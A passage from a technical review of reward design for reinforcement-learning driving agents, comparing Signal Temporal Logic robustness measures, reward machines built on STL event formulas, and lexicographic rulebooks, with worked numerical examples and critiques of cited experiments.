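where $\delta$ is a smoothed version of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The error function, erf, climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and $\mu$ is a constant that they set to 0.3. When the scores are close together, $A$ is nearly their average. When they are far apart, $A$ is roughly the average after the best score has been swapped for a second copy of the worst. "Always" treats the moments in its window in the same way, and "eventually" adds the $\delta$ term instead of subtracting it.

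The tailgater has ten margins of −15 and one of +1, which gives (−149 + 16)/11, or about −12.1. The steady driver still has −0.1, so it now scores higher. The tailgater's score also rises with every metre it adds to the gap.

Averaging can also hide a violation. Take the rule "always above 20 metres" and a drive with ten readings at 40 metres and one at 5. The margins are ten of +20 and one of −15, so the score is (200 − 15)/11, or about +16.8, even though the driver broke the rule by 15 metres. Singh and Saha argue that the sign doesn't matter in a reward, since an agent can learn good behaviour from a specification so strict that its score never rises above zero. But the ranking is also wrong here, because a driver who keeps a steady 30 metres and never breaks the rule scores only +10.

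Other replacements for the minimum make different compromises. The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) averages only the failures whenever there are any and counts the successes as zero, so ample gaps can't cancel out a near miss. Log-sum-exp (LSE) is a smooth approximation of the minimum. SoftMax is, for satisfied formulas, a weighted average that leans towards the worst score. Singh and Saha compare them as follows:

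| Measure | Sign always matches the verdict | Every part counts | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (minimum) | Yes | No | No |
| AGM | Yes | Yes | No |
| LSE | No | No | Yes |
| SoftMax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singh and Saha | No | Yes | Yes |

With a smooth measure, a small change in the trajectory never abruptly changes how the reward responds, which makes learning more stable. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) presents a smooth measure in which a positive score guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but a compliant trajectory may still score below zero. An agent trained on it might therefore be penalized for legal driving, but it would never get a positive reward for breaking the rule.

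Some researchers average over time instead. Akazaki and Hasuo, in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), define an averaged "eventually" whose score is higher the sooner the condition becomes true. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) also proposes averaging over time. An averaged "eventually" works better than the ordinary version for recovery after a cut-in, because a quick recovery earns more than a slow one.

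How much does the choice of measure matter in practice? Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots, none of them a car, and ran each finished controller 100 times. With the classical minimum, the five robots that had a safety requirement met it in at least 99 of 100 runs, but most of them didn't get far. With the new measure they were about equally safe and covered much more ground:

| Robot | Distance, classical | Distance, Singh and Saha |
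|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 |

We would expect this from shadowing, because once the safety margin is the smallest number, an agent that maximises the minimum gains nothing by moving forward. The walker went farther with the new reward partly by keeping a smaller safety margin, which averaged 0.59 by the classical measure, compared with 0.71 under the old reward.

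The result is less clear for the sixth robot, a running half-cheetah with no safety requirement. In the main comparison, it covered 542 metres with the new measure and 471 with SoftMax, the runner-up. But in a separate test of longer training, it covered only 416 metres with the new measure after the standard amount of training.

They also varied the threshold for forward progress in the hopper's formula, which bears on the claim that robustness needs no tuning. The hopper covered 15.9 metres with a threshold of 0.1 and 20.7 metres with 0.5, but it fell over in every run with a threshold of 1. So the designer had to tune the threshold. A designer can't freely tune a speed limit or a legal following distance, because the agent would then be training on a different rule.

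### Metres against metres per second

When a formula covers more than one quantity, computing its robustness means comparing numbers in different units. Suppose the rule is "gap above 20 metres and speed below 30 m/s", and the ego vehicle has a gap of 23 metres and a speed of 28 m/s. The margins are 3 and 2, so the minimum is 2 and the agent can raise its score only by slowing down. If the designer expresses the same speeds in km/h, the speed margin becomes 7.2, so the minimum is 3 and the agent can raise its score only by opening the gap.

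Balakrishnan and Deshmukh acknowledge this drawback and warn that training can become erratic when the parts of a formula use different scales. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical range. In their toast-placing experiment, Li and his co-authors rescaled the gripper's position, which ran from 0 to 100, to match the other predicates.

The designer still has to choose the range that divides each margin. Dividing the gap margin by 100 metres and the speed margin by 50 m/s gives 0.03 and 0.04 in the example, so the gap decides the score. Dividing the gap margin by 50 metres instead raises it to 0.06, and speed decides. The ranges therefore weight the rules against each other, much like the coefficients that robustness was supposed to eliminate, but their physical meaning makes them easier to defend.

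In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning* (2023), Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues used this kind of scaling for driving. They rewarded an agent in recorded German motorway traffic with the robustness of the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Including the rules in both the reward and the agent's inputs made training more stable and helped the agent reach its destination. But robustness replaced hand-picked numbers for only these three rules. The reward still had more than a dozen other terms, including penalties for collisions, lane changes and sharp steering, each with its own weight.

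In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Qian and Mitsch address the problem of units in speed control. They start from a mathematical model of a train protection system, a type of model whose safety a theorem prover can verify, and derive a formula that tests each acceleration the agent chooses. If the next speed limit is too close, for example, the formula accepts only full braking. The formula's robustness mixes margins of acceleration, speed and position. Qian and Mitsch point out that a car with better brakes than the model assumes would violate the formula, but should be penalized less for this than for speeding. They therefore rescale individual parts of the robustness measure with functions that keep the sign. One function cubes large speed violations, so an excess of 2 counts as 8.

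Qian and Mitsch noticed that rewarding robustness can make an agent too cautious. Under a 20-metre rule, a car following at 30 metres earns +10 and a car following at 100 metres earns +80, although both comply, so an agent that maximises this score keeps falling back. Their basic reward ignores robustness while the agent complies and subtracts a penalty only when it doesn't. They also suggest other shapes, such as rewarding the agent with the reciprocal of the margin so that it drives just below the speed limit. This reward needs care because it grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

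In Qian and Mitsch's experiments, a simulated car drove along a road with successive limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. They replaced a hand-written speeding penalty with the robustness penalty and kept the hand-weighted terms for slow driving, energy use and jerky acceleration. Training settled after about 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the hand-written reward. Some of the new agents stayed below every limit, by a wider margin than the original agent, but others still drove too fast when the next limit was lower than the current one. The safety proof covers the model, but an agent trained with a penalty can still break the rule and incur the penalty. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions.

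### Three German rules and a critic for each

Huang and his co-authors built the fullest application of robustness rewards to the German motorway rules. They looked for rules that a planner often breaks if it looks only a short way ahead. For example, a planner that looks two seconds ahead usually can't prevent a violation 2.1 seconds away. They left out speed limits because an ordinary motion planner can discard any trajectory that breaks one.

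They chose R_G1, the safe-distance rule, and a simplified R_I2, which forbids driving faster than traffic to the left. They also wrote a new rule, R_I6, which requires the ego vehicle to be in the rightmost lane when it encounters a no-overtaking sign. If the ego vehicle is passing a long truck with such a sign ahead, every two-second plan complies with the rule until the vehicle is so close to the sign that it can neither finish overtaking nor drop back behind the truck.

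From the usual actor-critic method, Huang and colleagues keep the critic, the network that estimates future reward. They replace the actor, the network that chooses actions, with a conventional motion planner, partly because an untrained network steers at random and soon leaves the road. Driving then works as follows:

1. Every half second, the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, each two seconds long.
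2. It discards those that the car can't physically follow or that would cause a collision.
3. The critic estimates the future reward from each state along the remaining trajectories.
4. The car follows the trajectory with the best total, and the critic learns from the robustness that results.

The critic lets the planner account for events further in the future. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, even a violation ten seconds away noticeably affects the critic's estimates.

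Each rule has its own critic, which trains separately for 20,000 steps. The planner applies weights when it combines the trained critics, so the rules don't have to be weighed against each other before training. Safe distance comes first, the no-overtaking sign second and traffic to the left third. A designer can add a critic for another rule without retraining the others.

Robustness alone was a poor guide to where the car should go. An agent that complies with a rule earns a positive reward at every step, so it earns less in total when fewer steps remain. If the robustness is a constant 0.5, a state 100 steps from the destination is worth about 32 and a state 10 steps away about 5, so a planner that looks for valuable states will avoid arriving. Huang and his co-authors therefore added a reward for progress along the route, weighted 8, compared with 10 for robustness. Most rules about following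 distance would need a similar reward, because a car can comply with them perfectly by staying away from other traffic.

Huang and his co-authors took 100 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings for their experiments. The recordings contain no signs banning overtaking, so they placed one in each scenario at a random position between 100 and 350 metres along the road. The ego vehicle started at 15 m/s, sometimes only 3 metres from another vehicle, and could detect a sign from 100 metres away. The critic's inputs included lanes, positions and relative speeds, but not the time since a cut-in, which R_G1 depends on. They had considered using the robustness values as inputs, as Peiss and his co-authors did, but found them too slow to compute.

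The published evidence consists of training curves and heatmaps. One curve shows explained variance, the share of the variation in actual returns that the critic predicts. Explained variance rose from 0 to about 0.9 for R_G1. It rose more slowly for R_I6, though Huang and his co-authors consider this the easiest rule to learn because it doesn't involve other vehicles. It fluctuated throughout training for R_I2, which they attribute to the many interactions between vehicles.

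Huang and his co-authors conclude that their method can predict and prevent violations beyond the planning horizon. The curves support the claim about prediction, at least for R_G1, but accurate prediction doesn't show that the method prevents violations, since a critic could predict returns almost perfectly for a car that always tailgates. The team also set up a planner that uses robustness directly, without learning, which would have made a good comparison, but they don't report how many violations occurred with either planner.

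## Penalising events that formulas detect

A formula can also be used to trigger a penalty. The designer writes a formula for an event, such as following too closely for ten seconds, and chooses a fixed penalty that the agent receives whenever the formula becomes true. The formula determines only whether the event has happened, and the designer sets the size of the penalty, so the reward no longer compares distances in metres with speeds in metres per second.

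Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé developed this approach in their April 2026 paper. One advantage is that people can read the events. An engineer who finds "too close for too long" at step 212 of a log knows why the agent lost points, whereas a robustness of −0.03 could come from any part of a long formula.

Another advantage is that one reward can depend on another. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step at high speed and loses 0.5 for each step too close to another car. Fast tailgating then earns 0.5 per step, while driving slowly at a proper distance earns 0. The designer could raise the penalty until tailgating scores lower, or could reward speed only while the gap is adequate. With the second option, fast tailgating loses 0.5 per step, however large the speed reward is. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors think that in highway driving, high speed should earn nothing when the ego vehicle is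 close to a collision.

However, a fixed penalty gives the agent less guidance than robustness would, because it is the same at every distance below the threshold.

### A reward machine, step by step

A reward machine can turn these events into rewards and keep track of what has happened so far. In *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan define it as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output, in this case a reward, on every transition. Researchers introduced reward machines at a machine-learning conference in 2018 to represent non-Markovian rewards, according to the University of Toronto's *Reward Machines* page.

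The machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state. If it is in state $u_t$ and $E_t$ is the set of events that hold at step $t$, then

$$u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, E_t), \qquad r_t = R(u_t, E_t).$$

The function $\delta$ determines the next state and $R$ determines the reward. In the usual version, an event is a fact about the present, such as "the robot has the key". Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors generate events from STL formulas, so a single event can cover a period of time.

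This small example machine for following distance uses invented rewards. "Too close" is a predicate, and the alarm is the formula always$_{[0,10]}$("too close"), checked over the most recent readings.

| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No car too close, ego vehicle fast | Clear | +1 |
| Clear | No car too close, ego vehicle not fast | Clear | 0 |
| Clear | A car is too close | Close | 0 |
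| Close | Still too close, no alarm | Close | 0 |
| Close | Still too close, alarm | Close | −5 |
| Close | No car too close any more | Clear | +1 if fast, otherwise 0 |
| Either | Crash | End | −50 |

Suppose the ego vehicle drives fast throughout. The agent earns a total of 4 points over steps 0 to 3. At step 4 another car cuts in, the machine moves to Close, and the speed reward stops. The alarm first sounds on the eleventh close reading in a row, which comes at step 14. If the gap stays short through step 16, the agent loses 5 points at each of steps 14, 15 and 16. At step 17 the gap is adequate again, the machine returns to Clear, and the agent earns 1 point. The total over the 18 steps is −10.

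If the agent had reopened the gap by step 10, it would have earned 12 points, compared with 18 without a cut-in. A short cut-in therefore reduces the agent's speed reward by 6 points but incurs no penalty, which is close to how people treat short cut-ins.

The alarm stays on while the tailgating continues, and this machine subtracts 5 points at every further step. Thirty close readings in a row reduce the total reward by 100 points. The designer could instead add a third state, Tailgating, and subtract 5 points once on entry. But an agent already in that state would get no further penalty for staying close and would only continue to forgo the speed reward.

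### From added robustness to events

The three researchers had started with robustness. Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, in *RLRom* (2025), presented a software tool that connects an STL monitor to standard reinforcement-learning libraries. The tool can add the robustness of any formula to what the agent observes, and it can add weighted robustness terms to the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + w_1\rho_1 + w_2\rho_2 + \dots$$

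In the tool paper, Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues treat the formulas as part of the design, to be revised along with the agent. Most earlier work assumed that someone had already written the right formula and that the agent only had to satisfy it. They doubt this because people find it hard to specify the right goal, even in a simple language, and an agent may meet the specification through a strategy that nobody wanted. In their approach, a user first trains an agent on the ordinary reward, then runs formulas over its drives to find out what it does, and only then uses formulas in training.

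They illustrate the monitoring step with one highway drive. A predicate for good following distance was false at several steps between 10 and 20. A second formula evaluated that predicate over the previous 15 steps, and its robustness was sometimes negative after step 20, when the bad readings were still inside its window. A reward tied to such a formula can therefore penalise an agent for a gap it has already corrected. By contrast, one adequate reading turns off the alarm in the machine above.

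The tool paper proposes reward machines as a next step, to complement STL monitoring. In the 2026 framework, several machines can run in parallel, and the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards. This keeps each machine small. Three machines with three states each have nine states to draw and check, while a single machine that tracks all three tasks may need 27. But if a reward depends on two conditions, one machine must track both, or a single event must combine them, as "fast and not too close" does.

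A designer could also translate each formula into states of the reward machine instead of using a monitor. For "too close for eleven readings", the machine would count the readings and need about a dozen states. Nested formulas can need far more, because translating temporal logic can produce a machine double-exponentially larger than the formula, as Alechina and Logan point out. Automata with clocks are more compact. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors leave the counting to the monitor, so the reward machine only needs to react when a formula becomes true.

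### Verdicts on an unfinished drive

During training the signal is always incomplete because the next readings don't exist yet, so the monitor computes an interval for the robustness instead of one number. The lower end is the robustness under the worst possible continuation of the signal, and the upper end is the robustness under the best one. The three researchers' tool uses the monitoring library STLRom, which computes such intervals, according to the *Breach* page of Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory where they work.

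Take the formula always$_{[0,4]}\,(\text{gap} < 20)$, and suppose the sensor never reports more than 200 metres. The lowest possible margin is then 20 − 200 = −180. If the gaps arrive as 18, 15, 14, 16 and 19 metres, the margins are 2, 5, 6, 4 and 1, and the interval changes as follows:

| Readings so far | Smallest margin so far | Robustness interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −180 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −180 to 2 |
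| 3 | 2 | −180 to 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −180 to 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The monitor cannot return a verdict until the fifth reading, when the whole interval becomes positive and the formula is true. If the fourth gap had been 26 metres, its margin of −6 would have made the upper end of the interval negative, and the monitor could have returned a verdict of false at that reading.

An "always" formula can fail early, but it can come true only at the end of its window. A penalty for staying too close throughout the window therefore can't be applied until the last reading. An "eventually" formula can come true early and fail only at the end, so a reward for recovering after a cut-in can be given as soon as the gap reopens.

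### Short formulas for training, long ones for judging

Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors use separate formulas to train the agent and to evaluate it on the highway. Event formulas, which trigger rewards and penalties, have a horizon of at most 10 steps. Evaluation formulas have a horizon of 100 steps and never affect the agent's reward.

Long formulas make poor training signals, partly because their penalties arrive late. Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the action responsible far more than one that arrives after 10. Long formulas also produce fewer verdicts per drive. A drive with 101 readings contains 91 complete windows for a 10-step formula but only one for a 100-step formula.

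Longer windows also make the reward depend on more history, so Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues began with zero or short horizons in the tool paper. To satisfy a long formula, they look for predicates or short sub-formulas that can only bring it closer to being satisfied, and reward those. For example, if a formula requires a long stretch in the right lane, more time there can only help.

A formula used only for evaluation doesn't have these problems because it doesn't reinforce any actions. It can check whether the short-term incentives produced the driving the designer wanted. For instance, an agent might briefly enter the right lane once every eleven steps to avoid a penalty, and a formula that checks for a long stretch in that lane would detect this.

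### The highway formulas in metres and seconds

For the highway experiment, Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors wanted an agent that avoids collisions, drives fast and prefers the right lane. They point out that these goals often conflict. They wrote three event formulas and two evaluation formulas:

| Use | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Event | always$_{[0,10]}$ danger | Too close for too long |
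| Event | always$_{[0,10]}\,\lnot$ fast | Not fast for 10 steps |
| Event | always$_{[0,10]}\,\lnot$ right | Out of the right lane for 10 steps |
| Evaluation | eventually$_{[0,85]}$ always$_{[0,15]}$ fast | At some point, fast for 15 steps |
| Evaluation | eventually$_{[0,85]}$ always$_{[0,15]}$ right | At some point, in the right lane for 15 steps |

"Fast" means a speed above 25, which is 90 km/h if the unit is metres per second. The paper labels the second formula "lazy" in its notation and describes it as "safe for 10 steps", but the formula tests only speed.

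"Danger" is true if any of the four closest cars in front has a lengthwise position $x$ below 0.1 and a sideways position $y$ below 0.1. According to EnvPool, a library that runs the same highway tasks, positions are centred on the ego vehicle and scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1. In highway-env's default scaling, 1 is 200 metres lengthwise, so 0.1 is 20 metres. Sideways, 1 is the full width of the road, or 16 metres with four lanes, so 0.1 is 1.6 metres. The right-lane test, $y > 0.6$ for the ego vehicle, fits this scaling because the four lane centres are at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

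The simulator measures distance between the centres of cars, which are 5 metres long, so "danger" begins at a bumper-to-bumper gap of 15 metres, a headway of 0.6 seconds at 90 km/h. At that speed, drivers in Germany can be fined for gaps below 22.5 metres, so an agent could keep a gap of between 15 and 22.5 metres, for which a human driver would be fined, without ever triggering the "danger" event.

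Taken literally, the sideways test also counts cars in every lane to the left, because larger values of $y$ lie further right and the formula sets no lower limit. An ego vehicle in the right lane would be in "danger" whenever another car was less than 20 metres ahead in any lane, which would work against the goal of keeping right. Taking the absolute value of the sideways distance would fix this.

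The duration of the 10-step tailgating window depends on how often the simulator makes decisions. Highway-env makes one decision per second by default, so the window lasts 10 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 250 metres. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page gives a default episode length of 40 seconds, and 40 decisions are too few for a 100-step evaluation formula. The experiment therefore needs longer episodes or more frequent decisions. With at least 100 decisions in 40 seconds, the tailgating window lasts no more than 4 seconds.

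The difference matters for both rules. Ten seconds of tailgating is more than three times the shortest duration that the court in Hamm accepted as a violation, while four seconds is close to it. For the lane rule, a car overtaking another at a speed difference of 5 m/s takes 8 seconds to move from 20 metres behind to 20 metres ahead. The agent could finish this manoeuvre without a penalty under a 10-second window, but not under a 4-second one.

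The default reward includes a right-lane term with a weight of 0.1, although Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors mention only the speed and collision terms. In the Farama Foundation's code for the simulator, this term rises in equal steps from the leftmost lane to the rightmost. An agent therefore starts losing a little reward as soon as it moves left to overtake, whereas under the event formula it has time to pass and return before being penalised.

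The evaluation formulas are lenient. An agent can satisfy the speed formula with a single stretch of 16 fast readings and drive slowly for the other 85. It can also drive fast in one stretch and keep to the right lane in another, without ever doing both at once. Neither of the long formulas covers following distance, so only the 10-step formula that triggers the penalty tests for tailgating.

### What the highway experiment found

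Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors combined these events in one reward machine and attached a reward or penalty to each transition. A designer can change the amounts to decide which goal takes priority when goals conflict. For example, the penalty for staying out of the right lane has its own parameter, $p_{\text{left}}$.

They trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. Every 100,000 training steps, they paused training, ran the highway agent for 100 episodes and checked all the formulas on each episode. They repeated this for several settings of the rewards and penalties.

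Performance improved during training under every setting. Lower values of $p_{\text{left}}$ led agents to satisfy the right-lane evaluation formula more often. Since $p_{\text{left}}$ is a penalty, lower presumably means more negative, so harsher penalties produced more driving on the right. This result is useful for the method because the agent received no reward for satisfying the evaluation formula, yet a penalty on a 10-step event changed its behaviour over a stretch that the event formula cannot cover.

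The experiment compares different penalty amounts in the same machine, but doesn't compare the machine with the original highway-env reward, a robustness reward or a plain penalty for each step spent too close. It therefore supports the claim that a designer can steer an agent by adjusting event penalties, but not that this works better than the alternatives. The experiment also doesn't test the agents specifically on cut-ins, where a formula about duration should have its clearest advantage over a per-step penalty.

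*Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL*, a research project's web page, reports stronger results for reward machines in the same simulator. One of its machines combines a stop-and-go rule with a safe following distance. The controllers obeyed the traffic rules in every tested scenario and never collided. The page also plots their training against several baselines. But the rules in these machines were encoded by hand, so the results are evidence for reward machines in general, not for events generated by STL formulas.

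A penalty also does not prevent the agent from taking the forbidden action. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors suggest adding a shield that would block the agent from accelerating while "danger" is true, so that this decision would no longer depend on the reward.

### Two experiments with a baseline

The other experiments in the April 2026 paper do compare agents trained with and without the new method. In Minigrid, a simple grid world, an agent that sees only the 7-by-7 area around it has to pick up a key and open a door. The reward machine moves to its second state when the agent has the key, and to its final state when the agent uses it to open the door. The designers trained five agents with the machine and five ordinary PPO agents on each of seven grid sizes.

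| Grid size | Mean reward, with machine | Mean reward, ordinary PPO | Ordinary runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |

The last column is inferred from the published means and standard deviations, which are consistent with each ordinary run either mastering the task or scoring zero. On the largest grid, for example, one run at 0.98 and four at zero give almost exactly the published mean. If so, all 35 runs with the machine succeeded, compared with 21 of the 35 ordinary runs. The ordinary agents succeeded only once on the smallest grid, which suggests that luck had a large effect on the result in any one row.

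The machine probably helps mainly by breaking the task into stages. The agents could also see the machine's state, which showed them whether they had completed the first stage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the extra information.

The cart-pole experiment tests an event formula more directly. The agent has to keep the pole upright while it moves the cart to region A, left of centre, and then to region B, on the right, where it should stay. The first machine gives 1 point per step at the start, 2 points per step once the cart has reached A, and 10 points per step while it is in B. Some agents reached A and kept collecting 2 points per step instead of going on to B.

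Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors then ran a second machine in parallel, which ends the episode when this formula comes true:

$$\text{eventually}_{[100,200]}\,\text{always}_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0).$$

It describes a cart that spends 300 steps in the left half of the track, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. Some of the 10 agents trained without the second machine stalled at a total reward of around 800. All 10 agents trained with it reached about 3,000, which corresponds to spending a little over half of a 500-step episode in B.

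This formula has a horizon of 500 steps, well above the limit of 10 that the researchers set for highway events. The long horizon probably does less harm here because the agent observes the cart's position and can tell from it whether the cart is on the wrong side. By contrast, a driving agent that observes only positions and speeds cannot tell how long it has been tailgating.

It is less clear why ending the episode helped so much. The formula can't come true before step 400, so a stuck agent in a 500-step episode loses at most the last 100 steps, worth about 200 points. At step 100, with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 300 steps ahead is weighted at only 5 per cent. B already gave five times as much reward as waiting, so the stalled agents lacked experience of B more than an incentive to go there. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors describe the second machine as a way to encourage exploration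 towards B.

Ending an episode works as a penalty in cart-pole because every further step earns reward. A driving agent whose reward consists mostly of penalties would instead benefit from ending its episode early. If tailgating ended the episode without a large enough penalty at that moment, the agent could learn to tailgate on purpose.

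## Ranking the rules instead of pricing them

Fixed penalties let an agent trade violations of one rule for violations of another. If each tailgating alarm subtracts 5 points from the agent's reward and each alarm for staying out of the right lane subtracts 1, the agent scores higher by triggering one tailgating alarm whenever that avoids six lane alarms. Any two finite penalties allow a trade like this, even if the designer never intended it.

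Some researchers think that no improvement in lane discipline, for example, should make up for a less safe gap. In their view, the lane rule should count only when the agent is choosing between options that satisfy the gap rule equally well. If only one option keeps a safe gap, the agent should take it, however long it then spends out of its lane.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) object to weights partly for practical reasons: weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need normalising. Suppose a designer tunes the lane penalty on a quiet motorway, where overtaking takes ten seconds. In dense traffic, the ego vehicle may have to stay left for two minutes. The total lane penalty is then twelve times as large, and tailgating in the right lane may incur a smaller total penalty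 than overtaking. With a ranking, the designer has to decide which rule matters more, but not by how much.

### How a rulebook compares two drives

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of all road users. No outcome is ruled out in advance, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to pick one.

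Violation scores have to remain useful when a violation is unavoidable. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above it, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

A rulebook also ranks its rules by priority, though it doesn't need to rank every pair. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. If the order covers every pair without ties, this becomes lexicographic comparison. The better drive is then the one that has the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which the two differ.

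In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the ego vehicle's lane and the car has four possible paths. A 1 means that the path violates the rule:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
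| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

In this example, "not blocked" ranks highest and path length lowest. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Length only decides between c and d, which are equal on everything else, so a comes last in both cases despite being the shortest. If the designer doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, the rulebook doesn't determine whether b is better than c or d, and the planner is free to choose.

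Censi and colleagues tried ranking lane keeping and clearance in both orders in the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, with clearance measured as a distance. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

### Why fixed weights only approximate a ranking

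Could a designer get the same behaviour by making the higher rule's penalty very large? Let $h$ be the violation of the higher rule and $l$ the violation of the lower one, and let the agent minimise $Wh + l$. If option 1 has the smaller $h$, the ranking prefers it whatever the values of $l$. The weighted sum agrees only if

$$W\,(h_2 - h_1) > l_1 - l_2.$$

In the worst case, option 1 violates the lower rule by the largest possible amount, $B$, and option 2 doesn't violate it at all. If $e$ is the smallest amount by which two options can differ on the higher rule, $W$ must exceed $B/e$. When option 1 fully complies with the higher rule, $e$ is the smallest possible violation of that rule.

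Suppose the ego vehicle can be out of its lane for up to 60 seconds, and the shortfall in the following gap is measured to the nearest 10 centimetres. To keep the gap rule ranked above the lane rule, the penalty per metre of shortfall must be more than 600 times the penalty per second out of lane. If the gap is measured to the nearest centimetre, the ratio must exceed 6,000. If the shortfall can be any real number, two shortfalls can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite ratio is enough.

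Replacing the weighted sum with another formula doesn't help either. Halder and colleagues note that, in general, no single score can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous quantities. Suppose such a score existed. For each possible shortfall, the scores would span a range from the worst lane-keeping to the best, and the ranges for different shortfalls could not overlap. Each range would contain a fraction that belongs to no other range, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which is false.

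Reinforcement learning requires an even larger ratio between the weights. The agent maximises expected reward, so it compares probabilities of breaking a rule, and these can differ by as little as one in a million even when the rule has only a yes-or-no outcome. Discounting increases the ratio further. With a discount factor of 0.99, the higher-ranked rule's weight must be another 20 times larger for a violation 300 steps ahead to outweigh a violation of a lower-ranked rule now.

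Fixed weights do work exactly when outcomes are certain and each rule is either kept or broken. The weights can then be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since each is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones. With 15 rules, roughly the number that Censi and colleagues report for nuTonomy's production code, the top weight would be 16,384. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies* (2022) presents "rank-preserving" reward functions, which turn ranked STL rules into a single reward that a planner can improve by following its gradient.

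### A rulebook inside a learning agent

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built a rulebook into a learning agent's reward. They chose a case where one German traffic rule overrides another. Drivers generally must not cross a solid line, but they may if something blocks their lane. The researchers created 1,000 such scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an object somewhere along an 80-metre route, and used 800 for training.

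The agent has three "always" rules: avoid collisions, stay in lane and stay on the road. If a planned trajectory breaks a rule at any point, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for that rule. The lane and road penalties are also multiplied by the distance travelled in the step. Each penalty then has a coefficient, which is normally 1, but the lane and road coefficients drop to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle.

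The ranking therefore works as a weighted sum, and the rulebook acts more like a temporary reduction in the penalty for leaving the lane. Away from obstacles, the coefficients don't rank the rules. Hand-set scaling factors also affect the penalties. If these were all 1 and distances were in metres, being ten metres outside the lane would carry the same penalty as one step with a collision.

The simulator's ground-truth data on blocked lanes triggers the reduction in penalty. The agent needs this data only during training, because it doesn't use the reward once it is trained. But training outside a simulator would require a separate detector for blocked lanes.

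Bogdoll and colleagues tested two learning algorithms: DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, and Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning. When the agents controlled acceleration and steering directly, the scenarios were too hard for both, and adding the rulebook reward made no clear difference. The researchers continued with DreamerV3 alone. It did much better when it chose a sideways offset and a generator produced the rest of the trajectory, and adding the rulebook reward then improved it further. It still failed in some scenarios, mostly because it returned to its lane too early.

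These results support relaxing the lane rule near an obstacle, at least for agents that choose trajectories. They are weaker evidence for ranking, because the comparison agent received the full lane penalty even where leaving the lane was the only way forward. A comparison with an agent whose lane coefficient was always 0.1 would have shown whether switching the coefficient helped.

A learner could follow a ranking more directly by keeping a separate estimate of future violations for each rule. Huang and his co-authors already train a separate critic for each rule, although their planner combines the critics with weights. In every state, the learner would keep only the actions that are best for the top rule, then choose among those by the second rule, and so on. But learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. If two actions score 3.005 and 3.006 on the top rule, the difference is probably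 noise, but the learner would still use it to choose between them without considering the lower rules.

### Trivial gains

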